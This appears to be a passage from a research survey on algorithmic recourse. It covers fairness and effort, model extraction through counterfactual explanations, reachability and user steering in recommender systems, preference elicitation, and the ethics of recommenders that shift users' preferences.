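Some fairness rules can discourage improvement in the group they are meant to help. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh study rules that require equal acceptance rates, either among all applicants or among qualified ones. A firm usually meets this requirement by raising the threshold for the advantaged group and lowering it for the disadvantaged group. The lower threshold lets more people in the disadvantaged group get accepted as they are or by gaming, so fewer have a reason to improve.

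One simulation used US credit data in which 34% of black borrowers and 76% of white borrowers were creditworthy. Gaming and improvement were assumed to be equally hard for both groups. When a firm ignored people's responses, either of the two fairness rules tested left fewer black applicants creditworthy than having no fairness rule. When a firm anticipated the responses and had to equalise overall acceptance rates, it lowered the threshold for black applicants only modestly, and more of them became creditworthy.

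Some of the effort that people no longer make under the fairness rules is effort that Milli and colleagues count as a burden, so this objection to the rules is not decisive. An applicant who could already repay had no need to improve, and a lower threshold gets her a loan with less work. Losing the incentive to improve does harm someone who could not repay, because she may now receive a loan and default on it.

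*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) applies fairness to the effort people make. An outside party, such as a regulator, decides which features are desirable for people to improve. The institution then chooses the most accurate rule that keeps the difference in desirable effort between groups within a set limit.

Suppose a regulator wants people to raise their monthly surplus, and the effort required grows with the square of the change, as in Avasarala and colleagues' model. Under the bank's present rule, one group raises its surplus by 0.25 units, while a group that needs twice the effort for the same change raises its surplus by 0.125. Since both groups face the same rule, the bank can narrow the difference only by giving less weight to surplus. Both groups then do less to become creditworthy, and the bank's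 predictions get worse because surplus determines who repays.

Efthymiou and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on census data divided by age, country and education. Limiting the difference reduced accuracy most when the groups' disadvantages concerned the desirable features. A better remedy in the loan example would be to help the group that has more difficulty raising its surplus, for instance with childcare during extra shifts. Hu and colleagues' warning about subsidies applies less here, because it concerns changes that do not make anyone better qualified.

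### What advice reveals about the model

Giving advice also has a drawback for institutions, because it reveals how their models work. If the bank in the loan example tells the applicant that her nearest accepted profile is (5, 5), measured by straight-line distance, she may be able to work out the whole rule. If she knows that the bank adds up weighted features, she knows that the boundary is a straight line, and the shortest route to a straight line meets it at a right angle. She can therefore infer that the bank accepts anyone whose two values sum to at least 10. A list that includes both (4, 6) and (6, 4) reveals the same line.

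Copying a more complex model takes more answers. Karimi and colleagues describe one approach in which an attacker trains a copy on many profiles, their counterfactual explanations and the decisions on both. They cite research in which this produced a close copy from relatively few queries. In another approach, the attacker uses each explanation to mark out an area around the applicant in which the model refuses everyone. Enough of these areas cover almost the whole region of refusals. Someone with a copy could use the model for free, look for weaknesses in it, or try to infer private information about people in the training data.

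An applicant can learn from a single explanation that the bank would refuse a friend with a similar profile. She can also learn what is in a friend's file. For example, if her nearest accepted profile is (4, 6) and the bank has given a loan to a friend with the same surplus, the friend must have at least six record points.

Institutions therefore have some reason to disclose less, but its strength depends on what they are trying to protect. Worry about gaming is a weak reason for a bank to withhold advice about features that cause repayment, because people who raise their surplus to get a loan become better borrowers. If advice about credit cards would ruin the bank's predictions, the bank has a reason to give the credit record less weight. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where fraudsters may easily remove a useful sign and the institution may have nothing better to use.

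Secrecy also tends to favour people with good connections. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They also cite evidence that many high-achieving students from low-income families do not apply to selective colleges, even though financial aid would often make these colleges cheaper for them. This is probably because they have less access to information about colleges. In Efthymiou and colleagues' model, people estimate an undisclosed rule from the results of others in their group, so groups can form different ideas of what the rule rewards. Withholding advice can therefore add to the unequal costs that Hu and colleagues describe.

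Copying and privacy are better reasons for caution, but they mainly justify limiting how many questions a person can ask. The attacks on complex models require explanations for many different profiles, while a refused applicant needs advice only about her own. A limit is not complete protection, because applicants could pool their answers, and a bank may be unable to hide a very simple rule once it gives any precise advice. A regulator could check an institution's explanations by inspecting the full model in private, without revealing anything more to applicants.

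A bank could also make its advice less precise, for example by telling the applicant to gain three record points when two would be enough. This would hide the exact threshold, but she would have to make an extra unit of effort to protect the bank's secret.

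## What does recourse mean in a recommender system?

The bank in the loan example makes one decision about each applicant. A recommender system, such as the program that picks films for a streaming site, chooses from a whole catalogue each time someone opens the page. Each item is a possible outcome, and it has to outscore other items instead of passing a fixed threshold. The user also gets no clear refusal, since she sees ten films and may never learn about another she would have loved. And while a bank looks at facts such as income and debts, a recommender system relies on a record of the user's expressed taste, which she adds to with every rating, click and skipped video.

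Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, consider it unrealistic to work out advice for every user about every item, since users never hear of most items. They ask instead what a user could get to see if she behaved differently. For a user u and an item i, they set out this problem:

minimise cost(r; r_u) over all r in M(r_u)

subject to the system recommending item i to someone with ratings r

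Here r_u is the user's current record of ratings and M(r_u) is the set of records she could change it to. She might be able to edit her old ratings, or only to rate films the system has just recommended. The cost grows with the distance between her new ratings and her existing ones or, for films she hasn't rated, the ratings the system predicts. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this relies heavily on those predictions being accurate.

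A user can reach an item if the problem has any solution. Her recourse is the share of unseen items that she can reach, and its difficulty is the average effort of reaching them. She may therefore have a lot of recourse by this definition and still be unable to reach a film she wants. An item is available if at least one user can reach it.

### Four films in two dimensions

Many recommender systems use matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict how much a user will like an item, the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. It works out the vectors from everybody's ratings, so the numbers have no labels. In a small invented example, though, the first can stand for suspense and the second for romance:

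| Film | Vector | Score for user (1, 0) | Score for user (0, 1) | Score for user (3, 2) | Score for user (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 12 | −4 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| C | (−2, −2) | −2 | −2 | −10 | 4 |
| D | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 5 | −2 |

If the site recommends one film at a time, no user with an empty history will ever get D. D's vector is a weighted average of the others (0.375 of A, 0.375 of B and 0.25 of C), so its score is always the same weighted average of their scores and can never exceed the highest of them.

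On a graph, A, B and C are the corners of a triangle and D lies inside it. Dean and colleagues prove that when a system recommends one item at a time, the available items are always the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the items. Each corner has its own region of user vectors, and the system recommends that corner's item to every user in the region. If D were a stronger mixture of suspense and romance, at (3, 3), it would lie outside the triangle and rank first for people who like both.

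The shape changes as people watch films, because the site stops recommending what they have seen. Once the user at (1, 0) has watched A, her best remaining film is D. She would also see D from the start if the site showed two films at once.

The films a particular user can reach depend on which ratings she controls. Suppose the site asks a new user to rate one older film, at (2, 1), from −2 for hated to 2 for loved. Her vector will then point in the same direction as that film's or in the opposite direction. The site recommends A if she liked the film and C if she didn't, so she can reach two of the four films and her recourse is 50%. If the site also asks about a film at (1, 2), her vector can point in any direction. She can then reach B too, which raises her recourse to 75%.

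In general, a user can reach every available item if she can freely set as many ratings as the model has dimensions and the rated films differ enough from one another. Dean and colleagues suggest considering this when choosing which films to ask new users about. Sites usually choose films that users will probably like or that reveal the most about their tastes.

### Results on film ratings

Dean and colleagues tested models with 16 to 512 dimensions on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the website MovieLens. They counted a film as available if the system would recommend it to a user whose vector was identical to the film's. This test is quick but misses some films that users with other vectors could reach, so it gives a minimum number of available films. With 16 dimensions, about 60% of films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 dimensions, about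 99% passed. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings. A film that the system never recommends will collect few new ratings, which may keep it unavailable after retraining.

More dimensions don't help everyone, because a user needs more ratings to control a larger model. In a sample of 100 users, those with short histories could reach more films under the smaller models, and those with long histories under the larger ones. When users could react to only five new films, five random ones gave them slightly more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings. The sample covered only the 1,000 most-rated films, so these tests overstate how much recourse users have.

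A user may also be able to reach two films separately but never together, as Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*. Suppose four films have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a site shows two at a time. Someone who loves the first and the third can't get both, because whatever raises one score lowers the other by the same amount. Films get opposite vectors like these when people who like one tend to dislike the other, and the system then can't represent someone who likes both.

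Guo and colleagues looked at the 400 most popular films in a MovieLens dataset. The system recommended 89% of them to at least one user, but only 8.1% of the possible pairs appeared together in anyone's top two. They also simulated a minority of users who liked both a topic of their own and a mainstream topic. Over 99% of this group's recommendations came from their own topic, compared with about 45% if the recommendations had been based on their true tastes. Guo and colleagues propose giving each user several vectors, one for each interest, and scoring an item by whichever vector suits it best.

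### Randomness and control

Some systems choose items partly at random, which helps them to learn what people like. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore ask how likely a user could make it that she sees a given item. They assume that

P(item i) = exp(β·s_i) / (the sum of exp(β·s_j) over all items j)

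where s_i is the item's predicted score. If β is 0, every item is equally likely, and if β is very large, the system almost always picks the item with the highest score. An item's maximum reachability is the highest probability that the user can bring about. Its lift is that probability divided by the probability if she does nothing.

Suppose a user's vector is (0.5, 0) and she could change her ratings to move it to (0, 0.5). She wants to see film B.

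| β | Chance of B if she does nothing | Chance of B if she changes her ratings | Lift for B | Chance of D in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (very random) | 24% | 29% | 1.2 | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 71% | 7.4 | 16% |
| 2 (less random) | 2% | 93% | 55 | 5% |

Randomness makes her more likely to see D, but only by luck, and leaves her little control over B. Curmei and colleagues likewise found in MovieLens data that more randomness raised maximum reachability on average but reduced lift. They take lift as a sign of users' influence, though they warn that it can be large merely because an item's original chance of being recommended was tiny.

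They also prove that a system can make every item reachable without losing accuracy. The method adds one number to each item's vector so that all item vectors have the same length, and adds a 0 to each user's vector. Film D would become roughly (1, 1, 3.74). Predictions stay the same because the new number is multiplied by 0, but the system will now recommend D to a user who moves her vector towards (1, 1, 3.74). To do so, she needs control over at least three suitably varied ratings, and the ratings that work may have little to do with her tastes.

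### The influence of other users

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends reachability to several rounds of recommendations. Its example is a user whose feed is full of cat videos. An auditor can ask whether the feed would be more varied now if the user had reacted differently in the past. If so, it is narrow because of the user's own choices. The auditor can also ask whether the feed would change if the user started watching dog videos. If it still showed only cat videos, the user would lack control over it.

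Other people's ratings affect her feed too, because they change the items' vectors. Sharma and colleagues call a feed unstable if another user could change it a lot by changing their own ratings. In their tests on MovieLens data, less randomness made feeds more stable on average. It also gave users more control. With β at 5, some lifts were around 1,000, whereas with β at 0.8 most were slightly above 1. Sharma and colleagues write in their conclusion that randomness increases users' control over their own feeds, but their results show the opposite and agree with Curmei and colleagues' findings on lift.

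These audits mostly examine a single scoring model, but a system may gather candidates by several routes before it produces a final list. *FunnelAudit* (2026) investigates why one such system left *Mary Poppins* out of a user's top ten. Switching off one route made no difference by itself, but it brought the film into the list when another part of the system was also changed. An auditor who tested one part at a time would have missed that route's role.

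Influence from other users can be welcome. If enough people's ratings moved film D from (1, 1) to (3, 3), it would become available. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study campaigns to change what a system recommends, such as those by TikTok readers who deliberately engage with books by marginalised authors. In their model, a system with limited information learns the majority's tastes and recommends popular items to everyone. Members of the majority can correct this by engaging more with a niche item, but too small an increase changes nothing, and with too large an increase the system misclassifies them as people with niche tastes.

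Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. Recommendations for the niche readers improved considerably, with very little effect on overall accuracy. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, a share few real campaigns could reach.

### Clicking to shape a future feed

Users can also choose what to watch now to shape what they are recommended later. Suppose someone enjoys comedy clips and beekeeping videos, but most people who watch the comedy have no interest in bees. If she skips a comedy clip, she loses 1 unit of enjoyment today. If skipping it also raises her chance of getting a beekeeping feed by 20 percentage points, and that feed would give her 10 extra units, she gains 2 units on average. This is more than the 1 unit she loses, so she should skip the clip.

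*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models this as a game. A platform announces how it will choose recommendations, shows each user a mix of content for a trial period, and then recommends one type of content based on what she watched. The platform and its users want the same thing, but the platform assumes that people watch what they like. In the main example, users with minority tastes skip mainstream content they enjoy and watch niche content even when they dislike it, so they look more stereotypical than they are.

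When people with minority tastes exaggerate their behaviour, they can harm their own group. The platform learns to associate those tastes with exaggerated behaviour, so it is less likely to identify members of the group who behave naturally. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are only two types of user, each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the other members stopped. Of the 100 American TikTok users they surveyed, about 60% said they took steps to shape their feeds. Researchers have since tested this behaviour in experiments.

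The platform could reduce the incentive to exaggerate by assuming that minority tastes are more common than they appear, though it would then misjudge more of the other users. It could also promise to ignore what people do with mainstream content, like an automatic private browsing mode. The user in the example could then watch comedy without losing her recommendations about bees, but the platform would have less information about everybody. A third option is to choose trial content that is enjoyable and also reveals differences in taste, but few items may do both.

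### Is this gaming?

Under the causal test for applicants, skipping the comedy clip is gaming, because it changes the system's prediction without changing the user's taste. But she wants the prediction to be correct, like the skilled programmer who rewrites her CV so that a hiring model rates her accurately. A loan applicant who opens unused cards gets a loan that the bank would refuse if it knew the facts, whereas this user gets the videos that a well-informed platform would have shown her. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) similarly distinguishes people who act strategically to get a positive decision from those who do so to get a correct one.

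If the target is what the user wants to see, she is also the authority on it. No event can prove that someone doesn't want beekeeping videos in the way that a default can prove that a loan applicant was not creditworthy. Treating her behaviour as the same problem as an applicant's gaming would therefore be misleading.

She has no such authority over other people's feeds. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that users may give inaccurate answers about their preferences to change what others see, or to help or harm the people who supply the content. Coordinated bad reviews are a clear case of gaming, since they make an item look worse to people who might like it. The readers who promote niche books also misstate their tastes, but if they succeed, other readers get books that suit them better.

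Users can cause problems for a platform even when they steer its recommendations harmlessly. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a Facebook user who avoids clicking on an interesting post because she expects a flood of similar ones. Her behaviour can help the platform while its algorithm stays the same, because it signals what she wants to see in future. But the data become misleading if the platform uses them to design a different algorithm, under which she might have clicked. The platform could instead measure how long she pauses over each post, but she may learn to control that too. Cen and colleagues recommend designing algorithms that give users no reason to act strategically and guarantee them some minimum benefit. Offering users a choice of algorithms, or better ways to give feedback, could help.

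### The burden of steering

When a platform predicts how long people will watch or listen, their behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who plays music while she works. She wants calm music, but she also likes a singer whose songs distract her. In the model, her deliberate side decides whether to start listening, and her impulsive side decides how long she continues. She listens to the singer for longer than to calm music, so a service that maximises listening time has a reason to keep playing the singer.

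She can steer the service by refusing the singer's songs, but she has to give up some enjoyment first. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8. A refusal costs her 8 now and gains her 2 on each later occasion, so it takes four later occasions to break even. Shirali shows that refusing is worthwhile only if

1/(1 − γ) > r_calm / (r_calm − r_singer)

where r is the value of each kind of music and γ is how much she values the next occasion relative to the present one. The left-hand side measures how far ahead she looks, and in this example it has to be more than 5. If the singer were worth 9, it would have to be more than 10. Steering is therefore hardest to justify when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, although she also loses less on each occasion by giving in.

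This threshold applies when the service's choices depend mainly on other listeners who want the singer. If enough people want calm music, she can get it no matter how short-sighted she is.

A button for signalling disinterest would reduce the burden, even if pressing it took some effort. Suppose she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, and pressing the button adds a burden of 1. She can press it and still accept the singer almost half the time, because the button makes her preference clear. The burden of steering is then about 5 at first instead of 8, and the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5.

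The model assumes the user knows what each kind of music is worth to her and the service can already predict how she will behave. A real service would have to learn to predict her behavior, which could take many more refusals. The model also keeps her interests fixed during a session, so it leaves out systems that change users' tastes.

Settings that work could spare users much of this effort. Article 27(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to give users control over recommender systems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares how auditors checked this. YouTube's auditors inspected recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options had an effect. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors reported that users could easily find and change the options. A user could change either set of options and still have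 to refuse the singer's songs one at a time.

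## What happens to recourse when people's preferences change?

A recourse program has to account for how hard each change would be for the person it advises, which depends partly on what she wants. Someone who enjoys her job will mind an extra shift less than someone who would rather be at home. In the loan example, the applicant's easiest route is to gain record points, because a point takes her 1 unit of effort and another €100 of monthly surplus takes 3. Raising her surplus would become the best advice if another €100 took her less than 1.5 units. It would also be the best advice if another €100 still took 3 units but she came to dislike credit cards so much that a record point took more than 2.

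Her preferences also determine how much the loan is worth to her. If its value fell from 5 units of effort to 1, neither route would be worth taking.

Improvement-focused recourse depends less on preferences in this example, because only a higher surplus makes her creditworthy. If extra work becomes harder for her, the recommendation is still to raise her surplus, but following it may take more effort. However, she could do so by working longer hours or moving to a cheaper flat, and the better choice still depends on which she minds less.

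### Learning costs by asking people to choose

A person's file reveals little about her preferences. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* gives the example of a bank that advises a customer to cut her monthly spending, when her spending has risen because of medical bills for a recent illness. Some methods require people to put a number on the effort each change would take, but most people find this hard. The paper's own method, PEAR, instead shows the person two to four plans in each round, all of which would get her accepted, and she picks the one she prefers.

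Suppose the bank asks the loan applicant whether she would rather raise her surplus by €133 or gain three record points. The first takes 4 units of effort and the second 3, so she picks the points. The bank can infer that the ratio of her effort for €100 of surplus to her effort for one point is above 2.25. If it then asks her to choose between €133 of surplus and five points, she picks the surplus, so the ratio must be below 3.75. Her true ratio is 3. The first answer was enough to settle the advice, because the advice would change only if the ratio were below 1.5.

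Real people sometimes misjudge what they would find easier, so PEAR treats each answer as evidence and not as proof. It assumes that

P(she picks a plan) = exp(−λ·cost of that plan) / (the sum of exp(−λ·cost) over all the plans shown)

where a larger λ means more consistent answers. PEAR starts with a range of costs that are plausible for the population and updates it after each answer.

PEAR also allows the effort a change takes to depend on a person's other features. A manager may find it easier to get a raise than a junior employee would, and a degree may make it easier to get a better job. The order of actions can therefore affect the total effort. In a small example from the paper, someone has to raise two features from 1 to 2. Raising the first takes 1 unit of effort, and raising the second takes 0.5 plus the current value of the first. She needs 3.5 units if she starts with the first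 feature and 2.5 if she starts with the second.

This differs from a causal model, which describes how much a degree would raise someone's salary. PEAR requires only whether a degree would make a raise easier to get, which the person seeking recourse can often say herself. But it assumes that each action changes only the feature it targets. In the loan example, it would leave out the half point that each unit of surplus adds to the credit record, so it would recommend raising the surplus only if a unit took less than 1 unit of effort, when the correct threshold is 1.5.

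The paper tests PEAR on census income data and credit data with simulated users, randomly assigning how much effort changes take each user. After ten questions with imperfect answers, PEAR's plans required an average effort of 147 on the income data, compared with 286 for a similar search method that did not learn these individual differences. On the credit data, the averages were 100 and 162. Ten questions removed about 91% of the avoidable effort on the income data when each question offered four plans and users answered perfectly, but about 60% with two plans and imperfect answers. Groups that the starting range describes badly may bear a greater burden because they need to answer more questions.

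Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, tested a related approach with 12 people playing fictional refused applicants. One version asked them to rate a plan and say how hard each change would be, then offered a new plan if they wanted one. The other offered several plans and let them alter any feature, but did not learn from what they did. Ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. Some participants liked the second version's greater control, while others found it slow or confusing. Because the participants were playing a part, the study concerns how pleasant the versions are to use and cannot show whether either one learns how hard each change really is for a person.

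A more basic difficulty is that asking about preferences can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research showing that after people choose between two options, they often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their original preferences were weak or uncertain. Their answers also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The paper is about AI systems in general, but the findings seem relevant to PEAR. Few people have compared a year of extra shifts with a move to a cheaper flat, so some of the preferences that PEAR records may have formed as they answered.

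### When costs change after the advice

Even accurate answers go out of date. De Toni and colleagues, who mostly assume fixed costs in their study of how time affects recourse, also prove a theorem about changing ones. They write the cost of an action as

C = the sum, over all features i, of w_i·|change in feature i|

where the weight w_i measures how hard the person finds one unit of change. Suppose there are d features, and all the weights and feature values stay between −k and k. Then

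average of |C_later − C_now| ≤ k·√d·(average of ‖w_later − w_now‖ + ‖Δ_later − Δ_now‖)

Here Δ lists how much the action changes each feature, and ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean length of a list of numbers. The first term measures how much her preferences have changed. The second measures how much the action's effects have changed, for instance because an extra shift no longer pays as well. The proof separates the difference in cost into these two parts and bounds each one. It also requires that no feature change by more than k, although a feature that can range from −k to k could change by as much as 2k.

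The theorem's limit is valid but loose. If the loan applicant comes to dislike cards, so that a record point takes 1.5 units of effort instead of 1, gaining two points takes 3 units instead of 2, an increase of 1. With k set to 6 to allow for a credit record of 6, the theorem guarantees only that the effort required will change by no more than about 4.2 units.

It also concerns the effort required for one given action, and a different action may have become the easiest. Suppose each extra €100 of surplus takes an applicant 1.4 units of effort. Raising his surplus by €133 then takes 1.87 units, less than the 2 he would need for the cards. If each €100 instead takes 1.6 units, raising his surplus takes 2.13 and the cards become easier. Following the old advice would then take him only 0.13 units more than following the new. In general, if the effort required for each plan changes by at most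 B, the old advice can take at most 2B more effort than the best new plan. But the small shift in his preferences matters a great deal to the bank, because raising his surplus would make him creditworthy and the cards would not.

The timing of a preference change also matters. Suppose extra shifts are easy for him at first, and he works until his surplus reaches €500. His credit record has risen to 4.5, so his score is 4.75. He is now so tired that another €100 would take 3 units of effort. Gaining the last quarter of a point would take 1 unit through more work but only 0.5 through cards, so he opens a card. This is gaming under the causal test, but he is already creditworthy and the bank loses nothing by lending to him. If he had tired of the shifts at the start, the cards would have got him a loan he could not repay.

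### Estimating what people would otherwise have wanted

The preference changes in these examples are unrelated to the decision system, but systems can also cause such changes. Research on this mostly concerns recommender systems, where reachability measures describe what a user can get to see but take her tastes as given. A system that maximises how much people watch over months may do so by shifting their tastes towards content that is easy to supply, or by making them more predictable.

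Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking whether a new system would shift users' preferences before a company deploys it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's preferences at every step, and a fixed rule uses these estimates to predict the user's next choice. If the predictions are good, the estimates may be good too. The researchers then simulate the new system. The system offers items, the simulated user chooses one, the model updates the user's preferences, and the cycle repeats.

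They also need to know what she would have come to want without the system's influence. They approximate this by simulating a recommender that picks items at random, and call the result her natural preference shifts. To measure how far a system departs from them, they take the items she chose under the system and ask how much less those items would have appealed to her if her preferences had developed naturally. They also make the same comparison with her original preferences. A system trained with their penalty maximises the sum of

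(appeal to her present preferences) + (appeal to her original preferences) + (appeal to her natural preferences)

where the researchers gave the three parts equal weight. An item therefore counts for less if it appeals only to tastes that the system has produced.

The table shows the average totals for four simulated systems. The short-sighted ones considered only the next choice, and the far-sighted ones considered the whole sequence of ten.

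| Appeal of the chosen items to | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Short-sighted, with penalty | Far-sighted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted system without a penalty pleased its users most, but only after it had changed their preferences. What they ended up choosing would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this, but it also reduced the appeal to present preferences by about 30%.

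These runs used the true rules by which the simulated preferences changed, which a real company would have to estimate. With estimated rules, the penalised system still scored far better than the harmful one (15.52 compared with 3.36), but the estimates overstated the harmful system's score, putting it at 7.17.

Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users and deliberately chose conditions in which a system would gain by shifting preferences. Their results show that the method can work, but not how often real systems shift preferences. The random recommender is also a questionable stand-in for natural development, because nobody forms their tastes by looking at random items. The penalty applies to every departure from the baseline, including changes that people welcome.

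### Whose judgement should count?

To decide whether a change is good, someone has to choose between the judgement of the person before it and the judgement of the person after it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state this problem formally. Their dynamic-reward decision process consists of

- the possible states of the world, s
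- the person's possible states of mind, θ, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions, a, that a system can take
- the probability of each new pair (s′, θ′), given s, θ and a
- a rating R_θ(s, a, s′) of each step for every state of mind θ.

In an ordinary decision process, each step has one rating, but when a person's preferences can change, the same step can have several, because she would rate it differently in different states of mind. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best under every way she could come to rate the steps.

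In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he never wants to see them, but if the system shows him one, he becomes a believer and always wants to see them. He rates the first showing −100 and each later one 100, so a system that adds up his ratings as they arise has a positive total from the third showing onward. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether this influence is bad, because they could equally describe a child who hates practising the piano and comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

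They compare eight rules for whose judgement should count. To see how the rules differ, suppose the applicant in the loan example could get her loan by working long hours for two years. Her present self values her evenings and rates each year of long hours at −2, even allowing for the loan. After one such year, she would care more about her career and rate each year of long hours at 3. Both selves rate a year of normal hours at 0.

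| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Verdict on the long hours | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Her self at each moment | For (−2 + 3 = 1) | Rewards a system for making her easier to please |
| Final | Her self at the end | For (3 + 3 = 6) | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Her self at the start | Against (−2 − 2 = −4) | Holds her to views she may have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The self she would have been without the system | Against (−4) | Gives no credit for helping her to develop further |
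| Constrained real-time | Her self at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Against, because the hours would change her | Often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
| Myopic | Her present self, looking one step ahead | Against (−2) | Overlooks later harm and later benefit |
| Privileged | A self that somebody has picked out as the right one | Depends on the self | Somebody has to do the picking |
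| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Against, because her present self objects | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last rule permits only courses of action that every possible self rates at least as highly as what would happen without the system. Among these, it selects one that could not be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

A system that relies on a person's initial self can still influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial self encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is. The natural-shifts rule has the same result, because without the system he would have kept wanting to be a poet.

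Changing how far ahead a system plans does not solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead may offer clickbait, which attracts attention now but loses trust later. One that plans further ahead can avoid this, but it can also influence people in slower ways and benefit from doing so. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between systems that do little and systems that depend on a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

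### Preferences about changing one's preferences

The person may have her own view on this, but the dynamic-reward model can represent it only indirectly, because she rates steps in the world and not changes in her own state of mind. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that systems should learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish that she didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish that she liked them. People also care about how their preferences change. They usually welcome a change that they bring about themselves by learning or practising, and object to one that somebody else imposes.

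On this account, to manipulate a person is to deliberately change her preferences without her permission. Manipulation need not be secret, since a person can know how a technique works and still not have agreed to it. Ashton and Franklin object to the 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues on these grounds. The method would penalise a system that taught the author to like mushrooms, even though he wants to like them.

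Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask her permission before making it, much as film ratings warn people about what they will see. This would require far better predictions than anyone can make now. They also admit that a system could bypass the safeguard by first changing her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences.

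Consent is also limited by what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argues that people's wants can similarly shrink to fit what they think they can get, without their noticing. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want something else. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), applies a similar idea to long-standing deprivation. Women who have never had enough food, schooling or legal protection may not complain, but she argues that their acceptance does not show that they are being treated justly. She proposes asking instead what people are actually able to do and be.

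One objection is that outsiders could use this argument to overrule anyone whose choices they dislike. Someone who gives up an unrealistic ambition and becomes content may have acted sensibly. The argument is strongest where the limits on a person's options were unjust. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship showing how inequality shapes what people want from work and how willing they are to take risks or speak up for themselves. They conclude that a comparison with no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect such harm. This applies to natural preference shifts too, since the preferences someone would have developed without a recommender may still result from discrimination.

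In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) asks instead whether a system helps people to be authentic. Authentic people, in his sense, act on desires they endorse on reflection and understand themselves well enough to know which desires those are. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and wishes she were a painter, does not meet the first condition. Recommender systems tend to make people less authentic because they learn from behaviour, which can be ambiguous. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or been distracted.

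But Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves. He cites a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after streaming services kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian themes. The danger is that people misread why they are shown something. In one of his invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman sees a lot of conservative religious content, concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and distances herself from her family. The system showed her that content only because of the neighbourhood she lives in. He therefore wants systems to explain their recommendations and let users control them.

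Kanwal and Tran try to combine several of these concerns. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being only within five limits:

- It should not set her immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- She should still endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with a suitable baseline.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
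- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

They write the third limit as

the sum, over all time steps, of d(θ_system, θ_baseline) ≤ B, with no single step above δ

where d is the distance between her expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. The baseline need not be the absence of any influence. For a teaching program, it could be what a human tutor would have done.

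The limits partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Her endorsement at the end is poor evidence if the system produced it, as under the final-self rule, but a cap on influence restricts how much of it the system could have produced. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments and do not say how to set B and δ or how to measure the distances, so for now their proposal only identifies what designers would have to decide.

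### What this means for recourse

Of these works, only those on learning and changing costs are about recourse. They examine how advice can fit a person's preferences, but not whether it could change them. The rest concern recommender systems or AI assistants, so their relevance to recourse is inferred.

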